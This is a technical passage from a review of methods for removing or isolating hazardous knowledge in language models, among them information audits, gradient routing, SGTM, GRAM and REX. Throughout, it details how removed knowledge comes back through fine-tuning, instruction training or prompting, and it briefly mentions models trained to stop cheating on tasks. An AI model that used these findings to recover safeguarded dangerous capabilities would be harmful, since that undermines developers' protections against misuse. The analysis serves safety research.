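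Models with higher scores tended to recover the unlearned knowledge in fewer training steps (rank correlation −0.70). But the score could not predict which facts would return. Given one fact that returned and one that didn't, using the score to pick the one that returned worked 50.4% of the time, about the same as chance. Such an information measure can warn that a model is fragile, but it can't show that any particular piece of hazardous knowledge is gone.

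### Training against the measure

If a score detects leftover knowledge, a developer may want to train the model to lower that score. Song and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty on their own score. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after further training rose from 28% to 39%. The model had learned to keep the information in places the audit didn't measure, much as a penalty on the output can leave two routes whose effects cancel.

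Reisizadeh and colleagues retrain their probes as the model changes, which makes it harder for remaining knowledge to go undetected. On TOFU, the model still gave 13.0% of the answers it was meant to forget, compared with 18.6% for NPO, but both rose to 20.4% after further training on a small part of the forget set. On a benchmark of news articles, the method kept its advantage after further training, with a knowledge score of 45.3 compared with 49.5 for the best alternative.

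Xu and colleagues' method, Forgetting-MarI, instead penalises marginal information, which is what the data to be forgotten adds to the data being kept. For example, if two newspapers report the same event and a developer has permission to use only one, the model should lose the other paper's phrasing and any facts found only there, but keep what both reported. Marginal information is also what separates a model from its reference model, so the method's aim fits the definition of isolation used here.

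Xu and colleagues measure the marginal information of the forgotten text by averaging the model's next-token probabilities twice, once over the retained text and once over the retained and forgotten text together. They then flip a fair coin to choose one of the averages and draw a token from it. The marginal information is the mutual information between the token and the coin. It is zero when adding the forgotten text does not change the average. Training minimises this quantity plus a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text.

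They tested the method on GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2-1B. A test for whether text was in the training data gave nearly the same result on GPT-2 after unlearning as on a model never trained on the forgotten text. In another experiment, they used the method to make GPT-2 unlearn sentences about three Harry Potter characters, one character after another. Its next-token accuracy fell to between 13% and 15% on those sentences and stayed at 60% on retained ones. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) ended at 38.5, compared with more than 61,000 for gradient difference.

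However, the treated GPT-2 scored 35% on a different Harry Potter book that it had not been fine-tuned on. A model that had never seen the forgotten sentences would probably score about the same on them, so the treated model's 13% to 15% suggests that the method removed more than the marginal information. Llama scored 28% to 34% on forgotten parts of a memoir, which was closer to its 25% on unseen text.

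Xu and colleagues also prove a guarantee. It limits how much more familiar a forgotten text can look to the model than it would if the model were reading retained text instead:

gap ≤ 2√2 × √(marginal information) / [γ(1 − α)]

The gap is the difference in average log-probability per token, γ is the smallest probability the model assigns to any token of the forgotten text in either setting, and α is the retained text's share of the total length. If the texts are equally long and γ = 0.01, marginal information must be below about 0.00000003 to guarantee a gap below 0.1. Real text often contains tokens with probabilities below 1%, which makes the requirement stricter.

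A small value is also weak evidence about individual facts, because the measure compares averages. Suppose retained and forgotten texts both mention two filters equally often. A model can then name the right filter for every virus and still have zero marginal information, because its average probabilities match those of a model that guesses.

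## How well can training confine knowledge to removable parts?

Unlearning methods start with a finished model, where hazardous knowledge could be anywhere. Developers can instead decide before training which part should hold that knowledge, then control which texts change which weights. Researchers have tried this with virology, cybersecurity and several harmless stand-ins. They judge the results mainly by ablation and retraining, using models trained on filtered data for comparison. In one case, they also report a statistic that takes less compute, but its results conflict with those tests.

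### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any text can change any weight. Training repeatedly runs a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the network reads some text and predicts each next token, and the loss measures how poor the predictions were. In the backward pass, the training program calculates the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

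*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) changes the backward pass by multiplying parts of the gradient by masks that depend on the text. Weights learn as usual when the mask is 1 and don't learn when it is 0. The forward pass stays the same, so R can still help predict a text about viruses even when only M learns from it.

One method for removing a capability adds new neurons to some layers before training the model from scratch. During training, it lowers the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers on selected hazardous tokens, sometimes below zero. It then deletes the new neurons and trains the model briefly on harmless text to repair the damage from the deletion.

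Removing the parts can severely damage the model's general performance. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Ablating those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. They then trained the model for 32 steps on web text and up to 20 steps on two virology documents. Afterward, the loss was still 0.03 above its original level on web text and 0.18 above it on virology text, which suggests that the neurons had held some virology knowledge. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation hardly changed the result, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

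### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking (SGTM). In each layer, M consists of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 MLP neurons. The developer sorts the training text into three groups, and SGTM treats each group differently.

| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | Whole network runs | M only |
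| Labelled harmless | M set to zero | R only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network runs | M and R |

After training, the developer sets M's weights to zero. Training on harmless text with M switched off prepares R for this removal and should prevent the kind of damage seen in the 700-million-parameter model. Most harmless text can stay unlabelled. Only 25% of it was labelled "harmless" in one of the two main experiments, and 10% in the other.

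SGTM also masks a different part of the gradient than Cloud and colleagues did. A neuron has incoming weights, which set its activation, and outgoing weights, which carry the activation to the rest of the network. Cloud and colleagues masked the gradient at the activation, which stops the incoming weights from learning but not the outgoing ones. It also stops gradients from reaching earlier layers through the neuron. SGTM calculates the full gradient and then discards the part that belongs to R's weights. This stops both the incoming and outgoing weights from learning, while gradients still reach earlier layers.

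These rules keep labelled hazardous text from changing R, but they don't remove knowledge already in R. Jin and colleagues started from pretrained models, so they had to add other mechanisms to move that knowledge out.

### Absorption

Gradient routing is most useful when some hazardous text is unlabelled, because a developer who could recognise all hazardous text could leave it out of the training data. Unlabelled hazardous text can change both M and R, so we might expect R to learn from it.

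Cloud and colleagues argue that R learns much less than it otherwise would, an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled text first builds features in M. Those features then help predict related unlabelled text, which reduces the error and leaves less for R to learn.

For example, suppose that the network's prediction is m + r, where m comes from M and r from R, and the correct value is 1. Gradient descent on the squared error changes m and r by equal amounts, in proportion to the remaining error.

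| Situation before the unlabelled text | Final m | Final r |
|---|---|---|
| There is no M, as in a filtered model | – | 1 |
| M has learned nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Labelled text has raised m to 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Nardo (2025) makes this argument in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, writing that the model has "no pressure to duplicate dangerous information" outside M. A commenter called this the main crux. The example suggests that the claim is slightly too strong, because R still learns 0.05. It also suggests that R will learn more if unlabelled hazardous text arrives before M has learned to predict it.

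Absorption requires M to be active while the network processes unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption in DEMix, an older design that runs only one expert per layer at a time. When DEMix treats an unlabelled hazardous text as ordinary, the ordinary expert has to predict it alone and so learns from it.

### Measuring what leaks

To measure absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They hid the labels of some Spanish stories and calculated how much the rest of the network had learned from them:

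1. Train ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, and record each model's loss on Spanish.
2. Train a model with SGTM, ablate M, and measure its loss on Spanish.
3. Find how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss.
4. Divide this number by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run. The result is the leakage.

In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens, 20% of the Spanish text, had no label. After ablation, the model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage, which is the ratio of the second count to the first, was 0.007. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from every token the filter misses.

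In the largest model (64 million parameters), leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. This is a large advantage over filtering, but there are reasons to think the figures overstate how well SGTM works. Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because many of its words never appear in English text, whereas virology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology.

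The loss may also overstate how much knowledge was removed. An ablated model may give Spanish tokens very low probabilities, which raises its loss even if it still knows a lot of Spanish. Shilov and colleagues correct for this in other experiments by fitting one adjustment per token, but they omit the correction from the leakage figures to simplify comparisons between model sizes. Moreover, loss after ablation tests only the interventional claim, which a Locked network also satisfies.

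### Large gradients without much leakage

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption in the gradients. They took a model trained with every Spanish story labelled, turned off all the masks, and gave it test stories in both languages. For each story they calculated the relative gradient norm (the size of the gradient divided by the size of the weights) for M and for R.

As expected, M's gradients were much larger for Spanish than for English, and Spanish produced larger gradients in M than in R. But R's gradients were only slightly larger for English than for Spanish. The leakage test found that R learned very little from unlabelled Spanish, yet someone who took gradient size as a measure of which parts the Spanish text uses would conclude that R is heavily involved.

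Shilov and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and suggest that the direction of a gradient matters as well as its size. If one story moves a weight up by 1 and the next moves it down by 1, both updates are large but the weight ends where it began. R can also learn things from Spanish stories that aren't specific to Spanish, such as that a child who loses a toy will probably look for it.

A third explanation is that a gradient measures how training would change a network, not the knowledge it already contains. A model trained without Spanish would predict it badly, so it could have large gradients on Spanish text. R could therefore have a large gradient even if it contains no knowledge of Spanish, and the useful comparison is with the gradients of a filtered model.

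The gradient norm therefore seems to be a false alarm, at least by the standard of the leakage test. The comparison is imperfect because the gradients came from a model with complete labels, while leakage can only be calculated for models with some labels missing. But a developer who required R's gradients on Spanish to be small would probably have rejected a network that had learned almost no Spanish.

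### Biology in a Wikipedia model

In a more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article one topic label, so an article on medicine might contain a lot of biology without being labeled biology.

They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on neighbouring sciences such as medicine and chemistry. The middle columns below give the share of the full computing budget that ordinary training would need to reach the same loss. The last column gives the amount of biology text needed to bring the model back to an ordinary model's level.

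| Model | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | General knowledge | Biology tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, with M ablated | 1% | 62% | 95% | 92 million |
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% | 92 million |
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general knowledge because the computing time saved on biology was used to train them on other subjects. The SGTM model lost some general knowledge but kept much more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the strictly filtered model did.

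The relearning result is the strongest part of this evidence. The ablated model needed seven times as much biology text to relearn as the RMU model did, and at least as much as either filtered model. It needed two-thirds as much text as all of Wikipedia's biology articles, which contain about 137 million tokens.

A model that is worse in general might also relearn more slowly. Shilov and colleagues checked this by stopping the filtered models' training early, when their general knowledge was about as good as SGTM's. SGTM then took about as long to relearn biology as the weak-filter model. But SGTM's biology loss fell faster at the start, and Shilov and colleagues suggest that ablation had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. An attacker who needs only part of the subject would care more about this early period than about the 92-million-token total.

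The model was also poor at biology before ablation, when it was only as good as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Trusted users would gain little from such a model, and a model that never learned much biology has less to leak. In another version, M had four times as many neurons and biology text could change some shared weights. On the same measure, that model reached 70% before ablation and 12% afterwards. Shilov and colleagues' best results for isolation and for access control therefore come from different models.

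### A module for each subject

Roland and colleagues designed their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), for access control. Next to each large MLP, called the core, they add one small MLP for every restricted subject. A layer's output is the sum of the core's output and the outputs of whichever modules are switched on. Training follows these rules:

- On text from a restricted subject, the core and that subject's module both run. The module always learns, and the core and other shared weights learn with a set probability, which was 0.5 in the main experiment.
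- On general text, the core always runs and learns. With a probability of 0.2, one random module also runs and learns, so that the core works well with or without modules.
- All other modules neither run nor learn.

The developer withdraws a subject by deleting its module. Four modules give 16 possible combinations from a single training run.

Roland and colleagues measure the results by compute ratio:

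compute ratio = training step at which an ordinary model reached the same loss / ordinary model's final training step

For example, suppose an ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and its virology loss reaches 3.0 at step 6,000. Another model with a virology loss of 3.0 has a compute ratio of 0.6. Roland and colleagues find the matching step using a smooth curve fitted to the ordinary model's loss. They prefer this ratio to raw loss because the same reduction in loss takes more compute late in training than early on.

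Much of the early improvement on any subject comes from learning grammar and common words, so even a model that has never seen the subject scores well above zero. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the model knows 60% of virology. The effect is clear in the first test, which used children's stories with four restricted topics. MaxEnt, in the table, is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make uncertain predictions about the restricted text.

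| Method | General topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM matches filtering both before and after fine-tuning, but partly because of how its settings were chosen. When the core never learned from restricted stories, the compute ratio on removed topics was 0.69, below the filtered models' 0.78. When the core always learned from them, the ratio was 0.89. At an intermediate setting, a small leak of restricted knowledge into the core could therefore offset a small general weakness and give the same ratio as a filtered model, so the ratio alone isn't enough to establish a true match.

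### Four dual-use subjects

In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of core data (web text, code and scientific papers), plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp, a programming language, stood in for specialised or private code. The core data included general scientific papers so that the model could learn the format of a paper without learning the restricted subjects.

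The GRAM experiments compared five configurations of one model, one with no modules and four with a single module, against five models trained separately on filtered data. GRAM performed close to the filtered models on general text, permitted subjects and removed subjects, using a fifth of the training compute. Each model was then fine-tuned on 512 passages from a removed subject, about half a million tokens, for up to 200 passes, and the best result was kept. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as the filtered models, while fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's apparent removal.

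A simpler method did nearly as well. It trains a model on the core data alone, freezes it, and then trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each subject. Removing the adapters restores the frozen model exactly, and that model is a filtered model. If the labels are complete, isolation therefore follows from how the network was built and doesn't have to be inferred from statistics.

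GRAM had two advantages over LoRA. Its modules worked well together, while LoRA's performance fell when all four adapters were active. GRAM also handled missing labels better. When Roland and colleagues hid the labels of half the data in a 400-million-parameter model, GRAM's compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. They attribute this to absorption. But they hid the labels at random, whereas a real classifier may consistently miss one kind of hazardous text. Cloud and colleagues' test with 20 virology words is closer to that situation, and it had a modest effect on text beyond those words.

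Roland and colleagues also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size. For both methods, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as models grew, and fine-tuning recovered less. But the fine-tuning sample stayed at half a million tokens, which was about 22% of the text on each subject in the smallest model's training data and about 0.2% in the largest model's. Roland and colleagues recognise that some of the larger models' greater resistance therefore reflects an attack that was weaker relative to their training data.

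### Why outputs can't settle recoverability

These experiments all rely on retraining, which is the expensive step that dependence statistics were supposed to replace. A network with two weights shows why it is hard to avoid:

f(H) = w₂ · w₁ · H

The weight w₁ carries the right answer H, which is +1 or −1, to a hidden activation, and w₂ carries that activation to the output. Suppose someone trains the network to output H by minimising half the squared error. Because H² is always 1,

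loss = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

slope for w₁ = (w₁w₂ − 1) · w₂

slope for w₂ = (w₁w₂ − 1) · w₁

Training subtracts the learning rate times the slope from each weight. The table uses a learning rate of 0.1.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Hidden activation | Output | Slopes for w₁ and w₂ | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | H | 0 | 0 and −1 | 0.1H |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1 and 0 | 0.1H |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

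Before training, all three networks output 0 for every question, so any correlation, conditional-independence test or information measure calculated from H and the output must give the same result for all of them. After one training step, the network that started at (0, 0) has learned nothing, but the networks that started at (1, 0) and (0, 1) pick the right option every time, because 0.1H always has the same sign as H.

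Recording the hidden activation identifies the network at (1, 0), where the activation equals H. It can't distinguish (0, 1) from (0, 0), because the activation is always zero in both. The network at (0, 1) has lost the connection into its hidden unit but keeps a working connection from that unit to the output. Even a complete recording of the activations can therefore miss a capability that one training step restores.

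The (0, 0) network is an extreme case because gradient descent can never move it. If w₂ is 0.01 instead, the output is still exactly zero but the network can learn. It takes about 55 steps to reach half the correct output, compared with six steps from (1, 0).

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, give a similar example. Two networks produce the same outputs, but on the forbidden input a hidden activation is 1 in the first and a smaller number δ in the second. One training step improves the forbidden output δ² times as much in the second network as in the first. If δ is 0.1, the improvement is a hundredth as large.

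They also found that outputs were a poor guide to later learning in a language model with 2 billion parameters. They trained it on TOFU without 20 of the fictitious authors, applied several unlearning methods to suppress those authors anyway, and then taught each resulting version facts about them. On a measure of how readily the model reproduces the answers, the NPO version rose from 0.112 to 0.326 and the RMU version from 0.032 to 0.257. RMU's score was less than a third of NPO's before this training but about four-fifths of it afterwards. The facts were new to both versions, so these gains came from learning rather than recovery.

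Measuring gradients directly can't replace retraining, though it would take less compute. The paper uses the gradient to prove a limit on how much one small step can improve the forbidden score. But the limit depends only on the part of the gradient that points in directions affecting that score, and someone has to identify those directions. The total size of the gradient isn't enough, as the Spanish experiment shows. Relearning also takes many steps, and the gradient changes after each one.

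### Larger models and stronger attacks

SGTM's results come from models with at most 254 million parameters. GRAM's come from models with up to 5 billion, but each of the two largest sizes was trained only once. By October 2026, Ward, Hu and colleagues had used gradient routing on models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but to remove cheating on tasks rather than knowledge (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, 2026). Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of the leading models or in a production training pipeline, and that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

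Both methods isolated knowledge better as models grew. However, Roland and colleagues point out that larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms, and that only their performance relative to an ordinary model of the same size fell. A misuser cares about absolute ability, so the public version of a model can become more dangerous with scale even as isolation improves.

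Another weakness is that the evidence consists of losses on text rather than answers to questions. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results. They did check that ablation raised the loss across biology tokens generally, not just on a few extreme ones. In examples that Roland and colleagues chose for illustration, the loss rose mostly on specialist words such as "viral" and "fission". These results make general damage a less likely explanation, but a model with a high average loss could still remember one dangerous procedure perfectly.

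A user can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect this to work against SGTM, as it does against filtering. In the comments on an online summary by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, a reader asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models can work out missing knowledge for themselves. The reply was that a company can monitor users' prompts and that supplying a whole subject in a prompt takes a lot of computation. A company can't monitor prompts once users have the weights, but the reference model has the same weakness, so the weakness doesn't count against the isolation claim.

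The retraining budget matters more for the isolation claim. A model that leaks slightly could match a filtered one after half a million tokens of retraining, yet relearn faster than it if retraining continued. Shilov and colleagues ran a more informative test by training until the model had fully recovered, but their model was about a twentieth the size of GRAM's largest.

Roland and colleagues also don't know whether instruction tuning, which most released models undergo, would strengthen or weaken GRAM's separation. Developers should check this before releasing a modular model, because such training undid most of RMU's effect on Qwen3.5.

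## Does heavy use of designated experts show that the knowledge is there?

GRAM and SGTM require a developer to train a model from scratch. Jin and colleagues designed REX ("relocating into removable experts") for models that are already trained. It adds new experts to a mixture-of-experts model, moves hazardous knowledge into them, and deletes them before release. Jin and colleagues measured how heavily the model used the new experts on hazardous text and how far its score fell without them, so we can check whether heavy use predicts successful removal.

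### How a router picks experts

A router multiplies a token's activations by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives every expert a score. The layer runs only the K experts with the highest scores, multiplies each one's output by a weight, and adds the results. The weights are

weight of expert i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over the K selected experts

Suppose K is 2 and a token from a virology paper gives experts X, A, B and C scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The layer runs X and A, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If X is a new expert and the others are original, the new experts' routing mass for this token is 73%. The average over many tokens and layers measures how heavily a kind of text uses the new experts.

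Routing mass is a dependence statistic, because it is higher on virology text than on other text only if the choice of experts depends on the topic. But the calculation never uses H, the correct answer, and a router can distinguish a topic even if the network contains no facts about it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, note that a router is a linear map, so tokens with similar activations must get similar scores. They conclude that experts' specialities come from how the network arranges its activations, not from the router's design. Because the router is linear, each of its rows works much like a linear probe, and Rathi and Radford's probes could pick out medical text in models with almost no medical knowledge. A reference model trained without virology could probably learn to send virology text to a chosen expert.

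### The steps of REX

Jin and colleagues applied REX to Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, once for biology and once for cybersecurity. These models have 128 or 256 experts per layer and run eight of them for each token.

1. Add experts. Count how often each original expert runs on hazardous text and on general text. In every layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference, including their rows in the router. Then weaken the eight originals by scaling them down, by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7.
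2. Mask gradients, as in SGTM. Hazardous text can change only the new experts and the router. General text can change only the original experts and the router, and the new experts are off while the network reads it. Attention and the other shared parts stay frozen. Hazardous knowledge in the original experts should fade, because nothing in training maintains it.
3. Separate the routing. Penalise the model if the new experts' routing mass falls below 75% on hazardous text (65% for Gemma 4) or rises above 2% on general text. A further penalty keeps the new experts' scores too low for selection on general text.
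4. Delete the new experts and their rows in the router.
5. Clean up the remaining network by applying RMU to the expert MLPs in three early layers.
6. Put the new experts back, run ordinary instruction training on the whole network, and delete them again. The public gets this last version, while authorised users get the one that still has the new experts.

After step 3, the new experts' routing mass on biology text had risen from 17–27% to 65–76%, depending on the model. On cybersecurity text, it had risen from 15–22% to 35–47%, with much less training because there was less text. The starting values were high because step 1 copies experts that hazardous text uses heavily.

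Step 3 trains the router to raise this statistic, so a high value is mainly evidence that the training worked. We may learn little from it about the experts themselves. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including Qwen3.5 on biology, Jin and colleagues set the new experts' learning rate to zero, so training on hazardous text did not change those experts during relocation. They remained slightly noisy copies of the originals, and their routing mass rose mainly because the router had changed.

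### Routing mass compared with removal

With the new experts in place, Intern-S2 answered 79.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Deleting them lowered this to 64.3%. Since guessing gives 25%, the share of above-chance accuracy that deletion removed is

(79.4 − 64.3) / (79.4 − 25) = 15.1 / 54.4 = 28%

The other 72% survived, although most of the routing weight on biology text had gone to the deleted experts.

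Chance is a strict standard, because a reference model would know some general biology. If that model scored 45%, for example, there would be 34.4 points of hazardous knowledge to remove, and deletion would still have removed less than half of them (44%).

The table gives the same calculation for all six combinations, before any cleanup.

| Subject and routing mass | Model | With new experts | Without them | Share of above-chance accuracy removed |
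|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, 65–76% | Qwen3.5 | 81.8% | 62.9% | 33% |
| | Intern-S2 | 79.4% | 64.3% | 28% |
| | Gemma 4 | 76.2% | 70.2% | 12% |
| Cybersecurity, 35–47% | Qwen3.5 | 57.6% | 43.2% | 44% |
| | Intern-S2 | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39% |
| | Gemma 4 | 49.6% | 48.1% | 6% |

Routing mass doesn't even correctly rank the subjects by how much their scores depend on the new experts. Cybersecurity text used those experts much less than biology text did, but in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, deleting them removed a larger share of the cybersecurity score than of the biology score.

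One reason is that a router always picks K experts. If someone deletes X in the earlier example, the layer runs A and B instead, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The model loses the answer only if A and B can't supply it. In REX, A may well be the original from which X was copied, since the two started with the same row in the router. Training should have weakened A's hazardous knowledge, but A remains in the network after X is deleted. This resembles the Backup network, in which R takes over when M gives no signal.

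Routing mass also doesn't measure the components that run on every token, including attention, a shared expert in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, and an ordinary MLP in Gemma 4. These stay frozen during relocation, so they keep any hazardous knowledge they had.

On Intern-S2, Jin and colleagues also tested versions of REX without some of its components. Without the routing penalties, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score by 13.8 points, from 84.0% to 70.2%. With the penalties, the score fell by 15.1 points. It fell by 15.8 points in a version that only masked the gradients from hazardous text, without the penalties or the rule that switches off the new experts on general text. So the penalties meant to concentrate hazardous text in the new experts hardly changed how much knowledge deleting those experts removed. The score after deletion was 5.9 points lower with the penalties than without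 them, but the score before deletion was already 4.6 points lower.

### Removing random experts instead

The new experts matter for biology performance. As a control, Jin and colleagues kept the new experts and deleted eight random original ones from every layer of Intern-S2. Over five random choices, the biology score averaged 78.9%, compared with 79.4% before deletion. General-knowledge scores on MMLU were about equal whether they deleted random experts or the new ones (82.4% and 82.3%). The 15-point fall in biology after deleting the new experts was therefore not a general effect of losing eight experts per layer.

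This control matches the number of experts but not their share of the routing weight on hazardous text. Intern-S2 has 256 original experts per layer, which together carry between a quarter and a third of the routing weight on biology text after relocation. Eight of them chosen at random would carry about 1% of the total. Deleting the original experts that biology text uses most would be a harder test of whether the new experts are special.

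Even a perfect control of this kind would not establish isolation. A researcher can show that the new experts matter by comparing deleting them with deleting others, but showing that nothing else holds the knowledge requires comparing the remaining network with a reference model. Intern-S2 passed the first test by a wide margin and still answered most of the questions without the new experts.

### What the cleanup adds

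Most of the fall in REX's scores comes from RMU. The table follows the biology score through the steps before instruction training.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Relocated, new experts in place | 81.8% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Remaining network cleaned with RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
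| New experts put back after cleanup | 80.8% | 61.9% | 71.0% |

On Intern-S2, deletion lowered the score by 15.1 points and cleanup by another 34.7. The same cleanup alone lowered the score of the original model, which had no new experts, to 33.3%.

Jin and colleagues put particular weight on the last row, where putting the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score by 48.4 points. They conclude that the hazardous knowledge is stored in those experts. I think this attributes too much of the knowledge to the new experts. Before cleanup, the same network scored 62.9% without them, so it must have held much of the knowledge elsewhere. The cleanup then changed weights in only three of the network's 40 layers. With the new experts back, most of the routing weight on biology text bypasses the experts that RMU altered, and later layers can again use the knowledge they store. The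 new experts probably hold some knowledge and also restore access to knowledge stored elsewhere. A test that restores M can't separate these two roles.

### What ordinary training brings back

Jin and colleagues then gave each version the same 250 million tokens of instruction training, on data without the life-science subsets. The table shows biology scores before and after this training. In the REX row, the new experts were present during the training but absent from both tests.

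| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% → 84.0% | 83.4% → 84.5% | 78.9% → 78.8% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% → 78.3% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.2% → 60.8% |
| Cleaned network, trained without the new experts | 32.4% → 63.0% | 29.6% → 64.6% | 33.6% → 55.7% |
| REX | 32.4% → 42.8% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 33.6% → 41.3% |

RMU alone lost most of its effect on all three models, and nearly all of it on Intern-S2. *Not All Change Is Damage*, a 2026 paper on unlearning, reports the same kind of recovery in Llama-3.2-3B, where instruction training on unrelated examples after RMU restored some of the target knowledge.

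The third row best shows what deletion had left behind. Qwen3.5 returned to 63.0% and Intern-S2 to 64.6%, almost exactly their scores before cleanup (62.9% and 64.3%). Like RMU alone, the cleanup had probably hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

Deleting the new experts had a more lasting effect. When Jin and colleagues applied the cleanup to the original models and trained them in the same way, those models ended at 78.8%, 81.0% and 71.5%, each about 16 points higher than the corresponding model that had also lost the new experts.

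The full REX procedure did best. By this final measure, isolation held better in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 than in Intern-S2, even though deletion alone had the least effect in Gemma 4. Jin and colleagues attribute REX's advantage to hazardous tokens going to the new experts during training, so that removing those experts removes most of what the model learned from those tokens. The new experts may also protect the cleanup. While they are present, hazardous text mostly avoids the altered experts, so training would do little to repair them.

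The second explanation would be a problem for an open-weight release, because anyone who downloads the public model must fine-tune it without the new experts. The third row comes closest to that situation, but it starts from the cleaned network, not the finished public model. A developer should therefore repeat the fine-tuning on the finished public model before relying on the 42.8%.

RMU's rebounds also contrast with its low residual score in the information audit by Goel and colleagues. The audit used other models and another benchmark, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a low score in one setting doesn't guarantee that RMU's effect will last in another.

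### Other comparisons of use and removal

Results from a much larger model look similar. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, ranked the 256 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-R1 by total routing weight on mathematics, coding and science problems. They then deleted the experts that were in the top 128 for science but not for the other two subjects. The score on GPQA, a four-option science exam, fell from 70.9% to 59.1%, while mathematics and coding scores changed by about two points. Ranking by routing weight identified experts that mattered specifically for science, but deleting them removed only 26% of the model's above-chance accuracy on GPQA.

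Dong and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which half of the experts to keep. The full model averaged 67.2% across eight benchmarks.

| Rule for keeping 128 of 256 experts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 17.4% |
| How often the expert runs | 31.6% |
| Total routing weight | 56.5% |
| Routing weight × size of output, counting tokens more if the experts change them more | 66.6% |

Routing mass ignores the size of an expert's output, so an expert with a large weight can still contribute little. The last rule corrects for this and works far better. However, it only shows which experts are enough for a task, and the deleted half may contain the same knowledge.

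Huang and Singh (2026) provide an extreme case in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*. They added private experts to the last two layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and froze the rest of the model. In those layers, authorised requests use only the private experts and all other requests use only the public ones, so the private experts' routing mass is either 100% or 0%. None of the 96 unauthorised requests in their stress test ran a private expert. But on a test of software tool use, the model still scored 50.7% without the private experts, compared with 72.0% with them. Huang and Singh state that keeping the private experts from running does not mean that the public model lacks the capability.

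Usage statistics may predict almost nothing about how much deleting a single expert harms a model. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested four such statistics, including how often an expert runs and its average weight when it does. At 200 positions in a text, they ranked the running experts by each statistic, deleted the highest-ranked one, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked expert. Across three models and 60 combinations of statistic and layer, deleting the highest-ranked expert was never reliably more harmful than deleting the lowest-ranked one.

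Redundancy seems to be the reason. In the early and middle layers of the model OLMoE, deleting seven of the eight active experts barely changed the average loss. An expert's routing weight at a given token did predict the damage from deleting it there in OLMoE's last layer, but not in the other two models. Engmann and colleagues' estimates are too imprecise to rule out small effects, and deleting one expert at one position is a much weaker intervention than deleting eight per layer everywhere.

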